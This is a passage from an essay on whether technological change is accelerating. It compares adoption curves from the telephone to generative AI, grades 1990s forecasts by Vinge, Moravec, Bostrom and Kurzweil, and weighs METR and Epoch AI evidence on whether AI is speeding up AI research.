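| Microwave oven | 1953 | 30 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 |
| Internet | 1991 | 7 |

The starting years are inconsistent, since the telephone's is the year it was invented and the mobile phone's is the year it went on sale. Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* (2014) made this objection to a later chart of the same kind. It argued that if television starts with its first demonstration in 1926, the internet should start in 1969, when the first message crossed its forerunner, the Arpanet. The internet would then have taken 29 years to reach a quarter of Americans, three more than television. The 1998 end date was apparently a forecast, since the bank's essay, which counted seven years from 1991, appeared in its report for 1996.

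The units also vary. Cox and Alm counted cars per person aged 16 or over, but mobile phones per registered passenger car. They compared air travel with its 1996 level, so if they had made the comparison ten years later, when Americans flew more, the delay for the aeroplane would have been even longer.

An even more popular claim was that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the internet only four. In *The Internet as Hyperbole*, Hannemyr (2003) traced it to a 1997 Morgan Stanley graph. The graph implied that only 28% of Americans used radio in 1960, which contradicts every other source he found. The US Department of Commerce put the graph's claim into words in April 1998, and a report for the European Commission included it that October.

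Hannemyr started each count when the technology had settled into its lasting form: 1920 for radio (when the first public station opened), 1945 for television and 1989 for the internet. All three reached 50 million Americans in less than ten years. Dividing his figures by the population gives adoption rates after ten years of about 46% for radio, 48% for television and 29% for the internet. These rates are rough because he counted everyone in a household as a user.

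### The telephone and the mobile phone

By Cox and Alm's figures, the telephone reached a quarter of Americans in 1911 and the mobile phone in 1996. Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated a working telephone in 1876 and sold his first two in 1877. Motorola demonstrated a handheld mobile phone in 1973, but Americans could not buy cellular service until 1983.

| Count starts at | Telephone | Mobile phone |
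|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 35 years | 23 years |
| First sale | 34 years | 13 years |

The mobile phone spread about one and a half times as fast as the telephone by the first definition, and more than two and a half times as fast by the second. Starting the count in 1946, when the Bell companies began selling a telephone service for cars in St Louis, would reverse the result, because the mobile phone would then have taken 50 years.

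The gap is wider when the threshold is raised to a half. Half of American homes had a telephone by 1946, and the US National Science Foundation's table *Americans' acquisition of high-technology products* gives mobile phone ownership as 53% in 2000. The telephone therefore took 35 years to go from a quarter to a half, while the mobile phone took four. The Great Depression caused part of the telephone's delay, because many families gave up their telephones.

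The telephone also needed a network that did not exist yet. Hannemyr describes how Bell's first customers leased telephones in pairs and could call only one other place. The first exchange that let subscribers call each other opened in 1878 with 21 subscribers, and early telephones worked only within about 20 miles. The first mobile customers could call almost any telephone in the country. Companies had to build radio masts, but did not have to run a wire to every house. Mobile phones spread quickly in large part because they could use the network that telephone companies had slowly built.

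### Comparing speeds without a starting date

Measuring only how fast a product spreads once some people have it avoids arguments about when it was invented. If adoption follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of people who have the product to people who don't grows exponentially at the rate c in the earlier formula. Going from 10% to 50% raises this ratio from 1/9 to 1, which takes ln(9)/c, or about 2.2/c, years.

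For example, 8% of American homes had a television in 1950 and 59% had one in 1954. The ratio of homes with a television to homes without one rose about 16-fold in four years, so c was 0.7 and the step from 10% to 50% would take about three years. The table applies this method to figures from Gizmodo, the NSF and *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating* (2019), an article by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

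| Product | Share of Americans or American homes | Time from 10% to 50% at that speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8% in 1907, 68% in 1929 | 15 years | Gizmodo |
| Radio | 10% in 1925, 68% in 1935 | 7 years | ITIF |
| Refrigerator | 8% in 1930, 44% by about 1940 | 10 years | Gizmodo |
| Television | 8% in 1950, 59% in 1954 | 3 years | Gizmodo |
| Home computer | 36% in 1996, 59% in 2000 | 9 years | NSF |
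| Mobile phone | 24% in 1996, 53% in 2000 | 7 years | NSF |
| DVD player | 16% in 2000, 76% in 2004 | 3 years | NSF |

Adoption speed shows no clear trend after electricity. Mobile phones spread about as fast as radio, and DVD players about as fast as television. DVD players were easier to adopt, since they were cheap and plugged into a television that most families already owned.

Seven products are too few to settle the question, especially since the critics chose radio and television because they had spread quickly. Including the telephone and the car would make adoption in the early twentieth century look slower. ITIF also concedes that low incomes held back many early buyers, so adoption is faster today partly because more people can afford new things.

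The opposite bias affects newer products, because charts usually leave out those that failed to catch on. ITIF lists home robots, fitness trackers, consumer 3D printers and virtual-reality goggles, none of which was in close to half of American homes by 2019. But it also claims that biometrics, which the consultancy Gartner had promoted in 2000, was still not widely used, even though millions of people were by then unlocking their phones with a fingerprint.

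### Adoption across countries

In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn made a much broader comparison, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. They estimated when each technology arrived in a country from the shape of its usage curve there. On average, technologies arrived 45 years after their invention, but the delay varied widely between technologies and countries. Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, welcomed research of this kind in a post titled *High-tech adoption happening faster, driving economic growth*, as a sign that the speed-up is "not just our imagination".

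This is better evidence of faster adoption than the American charts, because it covers more places and applies one method throughout. But like Toffler's evidence on appliances, it exaggerates the trend for the newest technologies, because a technology invented in 1983 can't show a delay of more than 20 years in data that end in 2003.

Although new technology now reaches nearly every country sooner, its arrival date is also a poor guide to how many people use it. Two countries may get their first cars in the same year, but one may end up with ten times as many per person. In later work on 25 technologies, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the gap between rich and poor countries in adoption delays had narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in the eventual extent of use had widened. They calculated that these two changes together could account for about 80% of the growth in the income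 gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, has spread faster than any product in the tables above. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users a year later, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. If each user is a different person, that is about one in nine people worldwide.

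In surveys, which count people rather than accounts, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, and about 55% by August 2025. Internet use reached 54% of the population in September 2001, according to figures reported by the Boston Fed. That was 12 years after the first commercial providers opened, whereas generative AI reached a similar share less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI first offered its language model GPT-3 to outside developers, would add two years, but AI would still have spread much faster.

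Regular use is much less common. Gallup found at the end of 2025 that about 12% of American employees used AI at work every day, and about a quarter used it at least a few times a week. Bick and his colleagues estimated that workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. In the mid-1950s, a typical American home with a television had it on for nearly five hours a day. Television took longer than generative AI to reach half the population, but it quickly filled far more of people's time.

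Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18% by the end of 2025. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so plotting the two series as one line would falsely show a sudden acceleration.

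ChatGPT's spread was still remarkably fast, but the service needed no new wires or devices and, for most users, no payment. Hundreds of millions of people could try it the day it came out because they already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. A technology that needs new equipment can't spread this way.

### Do people feel that change is too fast?

In 2015 the public relations firm Edelman found that 51% of people across 27 countries thought business and industry were changing too fast. In its 2020 survey, 61% thought technology was changing too fast. Since the two questions differ, the higher figure doesn't show that the feeling had become more common.

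Asking the same question in different years is a better test. The share of Americans who said they always felt rushed rose from about 25% in 1965 to 38% in 1992. Yet the sociologists John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey found from time diaries that free time grew by about five hours a week over roughly the same period. Cox and Alm cite diary studies in which leisure taken during working hours also rose, from one hour a week in 1965 to six. Robinson later found that fewer people felt rushed in 2010, when most Americans had a mobile phone. In Rosa's terms, people's sense of the pace of life can change independently of technology, sometimes in the opposite direction.

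Earlier generations also thought that change had become uniquely fast. ITIF quotes the American historian Henry Adams, who saw a huge electric generator at the Paris exhibition of 1900 and felt his "historical neck broken" by the sudden arrival of new forces. Adams later proposed a law of acceleration, and in 1909 he used it to make a forecast. He assumed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, bringing human thought to its limit in 1921. ITIF also quotes Toffler, who in 1970 expected the changes of his own time to be bigger and deeper than the industrial revolution.

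### How far to trust the feeling

ITIF argues that people exaggerate the pace of change because they notice a few fast-moving products, above all their phones, and ignore everything that hardly changes. Writers and speakers encourage this exaggeration because "nothing new here" attracts no audience. Exponential improvements in hardware may not bring exponential benefits, since a computer that is twice as fast mostly does the same work a little sooner. ITIF adds that faster technical change should have raised productivity growth, which was low when it wrote.

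Its main comparison is with the early twentieth century. The number of registered motor vehicles in the United States grew from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926. It doubled about every 2.3 years, nearly as fast as the number of transistors on a chip under Moore's law. American electric utilities generated 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 69 billion in 1926. However, almost anything successful grows at such rates when it starts from nearly nothing, so these figures are stronger evidence that cities changed quickly than that technology as a whole did.

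Other sceptics point to the years from 1890 to 1905, which brought radio, the first powered flight, the discovery of radioactivity and Einstein's special relativity. Few later 15-year periods look as impressive, though the middle of the century had its own burst, with the transistor, the laser, optical fibre and satellites. But these are dates of discovery, and the vehicle figures show that most people's lives changed later. Picking the best 15 years in a century also makes the rest look slow, just as putting too many recent events on a timeline makes the present look fast.

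Generative AI is the best counterexample to ITIF's argument, judged by ITIF's own measure. ITIF noted that televisions were in half of American homes eight years after they went on sale, and that many recent products were still far below that after a decade. Generative AI reached more than half of working-age adults in about three years. This shows that one product can now spread faster than any before it, although ITIF's 2019 examples seemed to be evidence against that. One product is still weak evidence about technology in general, particularly when someone can count as a user after visiting a free website once.

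The long history of complaints that life is accelerating doesn't prove them wrong. If change had been speeding up since 1800, Adams, Toffler and Vinge would all have been right, but people would probably have complained just as much if it had been fast and steady. When income per person grows by 2% a year, it quadruples in a 70-year lifetime. At 0.1% a year, a generous figure for most of history, it rises by 7%. So people in 1900, 1970 and 1993 could all have been right that their world was changing far faster than their distant ancestors' had, even if it was changing no faster in 1993 than in 1900.

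## How the forecasts of the 1990s have turned out, and what AI progress shows

Vinge gave exact dates in 1993, 2005 and 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making the same kind of claim for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" never expires if people keep repeating it. Others in the debate also named dates, many of which have now passed.

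| Forecaster | Forecast | Date given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec (1998) | 10¹⁴ operations per second for about $1,000 | 2020s | Roughly met in 2025 |
| Moravec (1999) | Household robots with lizard-like minds | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec (1999) | Robots with human intelligence | 2040 | Open |
| Bostrom (1998) | Supercomputers reach 10¹⁴ operations per second | 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
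| Bostrom (1998) | Supercomputers reach 10¹⁷ operations per second | 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Bostrom (1998) | Neuroscience explains the brain's learning well enough to copy it | About 2012 | Missed |
| Bostrom (2008) | Superintelligence, at odds below 50% | 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Over 100 predictions about daily life and technology | 2009 | 30% to 42% of gradings at least weakly true |
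| Kurzweil (1999) | 105 more of the same kind | 2019 | 24% of gradings at least weakly true |
| Kurzweil (2005) | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Yudkowsky (2000) | A self-improving AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target missed |
| Drexler | Molecular assemblers | None that he defended in public | None demonstrated |

### Hardware on time, robots late

The forecasts about computing power did best. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in June 2018. The record had doubled every 15 months since the 1997 machine that Bostrom started with, in the middle of the range he assumed. He had also warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012. That warning was sound, as the record doubled only every 23 months from 2018 to November 2025.

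Moravec was too optimistic about the trend but about right on when personal computers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of his 1998 book, he wrote that the doubling time of computing power had fallen from two years to one over three decades, and called the growth "faster than exponential". A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, about 20 doublings short of his estimate for the brain. At one doubling a year, personal computers would have reached that estimate in 2017. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, that performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. The 20 doublings therefore took about 17 months each, and the card reaches that speed only on work that a program can split into many parallel parts.

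His estimate of the brain's computing power had also risen. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he put it at 10¹² operations per second, and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years by linking a million microprocessors. By the end of the 1970s, he expected a supercomputer to reach it in about 20 years if AI received as much effort as the weapons laboratories. A machine at Sandia, one of those laboratories, did reach 10¹² in 1996, but he had already raised his estimate to 10¹³, and he soon raised it to 10¹⁴.

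Matching the brain's estimated computing power did not produce human-level AI. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI programs use. That is ten times Moravec's final estimate, but no program running on such a chip had a human's general intelligence. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a finished mind. Finding the right program takes far more, and training a large AI model can occupy thousands of these chips for months.

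Moravec's robot forecasts were wrong about both the timing and the order of progress. *Rise of the Robots*, in Scientific American, predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. Another of his essays, *Robots*, puts the lizard stage in 2020 and the abilities of larger mammals in 2030. By 2026 many homes had a small robot that vacuumed, but hardly any had one that could do the rest. Moravec expected machines to gain abilities in the same order as animals, from lizard to mammal to human. Instead, they learned to write essays and computer programs before they could reliably tidy a kitchen. He had himself observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

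Bostrom was right that learning mattered most and nearly right about when a breakthrough would come, but wrong about the method. He thought backpropagation, which trains an artificial neural network by passing its errors backwards to adjust its connections, worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, so he looked to neuroscience for something better. AlexNet, a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, the year he had guessed for the breakthrough. Its designers had trained it by backpropagation on two graphics cards made for video games. Researchers still use backpropagation to train language models.

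Yudkowsky owned T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but said in 1998 that the year was a target, not a prediction. His actual guess was the same as Vinge's window. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) described a project to build a self-improving AI. In it, he wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it. When he announced the plan, he made the 2010 target conditional on starting soon. Armstrong and Sotala, who studied the record of AI predictions, treat such a plan as a prediction that it will succeed if someone carries it out. The missed target shows that Yudkowsky was overconfident about the project, but it is weaker evidence of when he thought the Singularity would come.

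Drexler left no comparable forecast to check. In one of the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that Drexler had dramatic private opinions about how soon nanotechnology would arrive but had not, as far as Hanson knew, defended them in public.

As of October 2026, Vinge's forecast has four years left to run. AI systems outperform most people on many written tests, but people disagree about whether any of them has reached general human intelligence, let alone passed it. Vinge was probably wrong to think, in 1993, that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building it from scratch. Among other amplification projects, he proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. Garry Kasparov played the first well-known match of this kind in 1998. For some years the teams were stronger than computers alone, but the programs eventually became so good that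 a human partner had little to add.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil made more checkable predictions than anyone else in the debate, and he has graded them himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a 2010 essay in The Kurzweil Library, he reviewed forecasts going back 25 years, including 147 for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 127 of those as correct, or 86%. In an earlier count, 102 out of 108 were judged correct, or 94%.

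Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, graded ten of Kurzweil's predictions himself and found five at least partly true. He thought other people should do the grading, so he recruited volunteers. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), nine of them graded predictions from a list of 172 on a five-point scale from true to false. They marked 42% of the predictions they graded as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, marked 30% as true or weakly true and 57% as false or weakly false.

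Part of the gap between 86% and these figures comes from how people divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Counted as two predictions, this scores 50%, but as one prediction it could count as a success or a failure. Vague wording also leaves room for a sympathetic reading, which Kurzweil was more likely than anyone to give his own predictions. The volunteers may also have overlooked new products that already existed, but they would have had to overlook a great many to account for the whole difference.

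In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 predictions and 34 volunteers. In his instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told the volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true, and to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide about the rest. Only five predictions got the same rating from everyone who graded them, and that rating was false. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality. For example, he expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

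His software forecasts were better than his hardware ones. A reader of Armstrong's results noted that there was no sign of carbon nanotube computer chips, but that speech recognition, automatic translation and large neural networks had come into wide use shortly before 2019. Given the methods of the time, few people in 1999 would have expected this.

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that he gets the facts right and the dates wrong. He might be ten years early, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Under either theory, his predictions for 2009 should have come true by 2019. His predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029 under the first theory and by 2039 under the second. His dates are wrong in both cases, and by his own standard a prediction that comes true ten years late has failed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* recalls that he began studying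 technological trends because he thought many technology businesses failed through bad timing, not bad products.

These scores can't show how much skill he had, because nobody has graded a comparable set of 1999 predictions by other people. Whether 42% is a good score depends on how surprising the predictions were. Many of them also depend on one another, since dozens rest on the same assumption about faster chips.

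### The symptoms Vinge told people to watch for

Vinge also predicted in 1993 that, as a Singularity approached, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until the truly productive jobs belonged to a shrinking elite. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is a striking change in skilled work, but a weak sign of a Singularity, because any period of steady automation would bring similar changes, and Vinge already saw them in 1993 in programs for algebra and engineering design.

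Lasting technological unemployment would be a stronger sign, but it had not appeared by the summer of 2026. Vinge specified in 1998 that he meant persistent unemployment, not jobs moving from one sector to another. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no general loss of work, but they did find that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Young people struggling to enter a few occupations could be the start of what Vinge described, or they could find work elsewhere, as earlier generations did.

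He also expected the most effective research organisations to stop suffering from crippling shortages of scientists and engineers, because machines would do more of the work. AI companies showed little sign of this in 2025. That June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that they were still hard to replace.

Vinge's best forecast was about how people build software. He wrote in 1998 that if programmers kept designing systems step by step, with predictable results, he would bet that complexity would defeat them. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. AlexNet appeared 14 years later, within that period. Researchers now train the leading AI systems instead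 of writing out their rules. They do not fully understand how these systems work, and study their behaviour by experiment, much as biologists study animals.

He even expected people to accept such systems where lives were at stake, just as they had long relied on dogs. Since 2020, Waymo has carried passengers in driverless cars that use neural networks to recognise what is on the road. However, the biological approach has not replaced the older kind of engineering. Banks and operating systems still run mostly on conventional programs, as do the computers that train AI, and the code that Claude writes is also conventional.

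His signs of failure are harder to interpret. One was that hardware performance would level off because engineers could not automate enough of the design work. Clock speeds did stall after about 2004, but the cause was heat, and chip designers have continued to automate their work.

Software disasters have also continued. Vinge imagined that later analysts would call the Y2K bug the first famous case of software getting out of hand. The bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits, caused little damage, but in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted flights around the world. Vinge said that some disasters would happen even on the way to a Singularity, so this evidence fits both of his scenarios.

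### Is AI itself speeding up?

METR and Epoch AI publish the two broadest measures of AI progress. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. METR works it out in four steps:

1. Skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
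3. METR fits an S-curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time and b sets how steeply the chance falls.
4. The horizon is h, the length at which the chance of success is 50%.

If b is 0.8, a system with a one-hour horizon completes about 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A long horizon therefore does not mean that a system is reliable. This system would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person less than 11 minutes.

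The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests, even though some systems didn't take all of them. Epoch assumes that a system's score on a test depends on the gap between the system's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D, roughly as 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a is a constant for each test. It estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two systems that took none of the same tests by using other systems that share tests with both.

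| Model | Released | METR time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 167 |

Progress on both measures sped up around 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

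The evidence for a continuing acceleration is much weaker. In a later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, the index rose 14 points a year from September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose about 16 points a year. Progress seems to have sped up once, as companies began training models to reason at length before answering. This may resemble the jump in genome sequencing, where a new method sped up progress for a few years.

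METR's newest figures can't settle the matter. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The original figures imply a doubling time of 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. If the correction lowered only the later figure, and by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. Several later estimates are also close to four months.

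METR is also running out of tasks difficult enough to test the newest systems. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the system fails. When a system completes nearly every task, one or two lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours. The chart would therefore look much the same whether the horizon was now growing faster or more slowly than before.

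The two measures also bear on a question Finney and Hanson could not settle in 1998, whether software improves in proportion to computing power or, as in Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", only with its logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which has much the same effect as doubling computing power, adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. This fits Murphy's Counterpoint, in which each doubling brings an equal gain. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the index rose by 24 points while the time horizon doubled about six times, or once for every 4 points. Measured by time horizon, AI has therefore improved roughly in proportion to effective computing power, as Finney supposed.

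Both descriptions fit the same systems. Steady progress appears as a straight line on the index and as an exponential curve on the time horizon. Vinge admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software, and whether progress is accelerating depends on the measure chosen.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Vinge's feedback premise requires intelligent machines to speed up the creation of their successors. AI can also improve faster without any help from AI, because companies spend more or find a better method, so faster progress alone doesn't confirm the premise.

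The AI companies say this has begun, but most of the evidence is their own. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration.

These two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly, but its work actually takes time, uses scarce computers and needs checking.

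In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for having an automated AI researcher, as Yudkowsky set a target of 2010.

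The technology writer Ramez Naam was unconvinced. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that agents can complete research work without doing it well. The researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general verdict, and such tests quickly become outdated, but this one did not rely on a company evaluating its own work.

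The timing of the speed-up is the best evidence against feedback as its main cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, when Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. AI's share of the research then rose steeply in 2026, while Epoch's index kept climbing at about the same rate. Some effects may take a year or more to appear, because today's research goes into later models. But the record so far fits the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback is real but probably too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

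The evidence so far supports Vinge's third premise, that more intelligent minds make faster progress, better than his fourth, that each generation of minds will take less time than the last. Machines that are not superhuman already save researchers time on well-defined tasks, but there is no clear sign that this help is progressively shortening the intervals between generations of AI models.

Even a clear acceleration in AI would be weak evidence that other technologies are accelerating. Both measures mostly test work that a system can do on a computer, where it can try an answer, check it and try again within minutes. A better battery or aircraft also needs materials, factories and physical tests. Most of the cost and performance records for such technologies also end before the recent jump in AI, so they cannot show its effects. A new drug usually spends years in clinical trials, so one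 that AI helps discover in 2026 is unlikely to reach patients before the 2030s.
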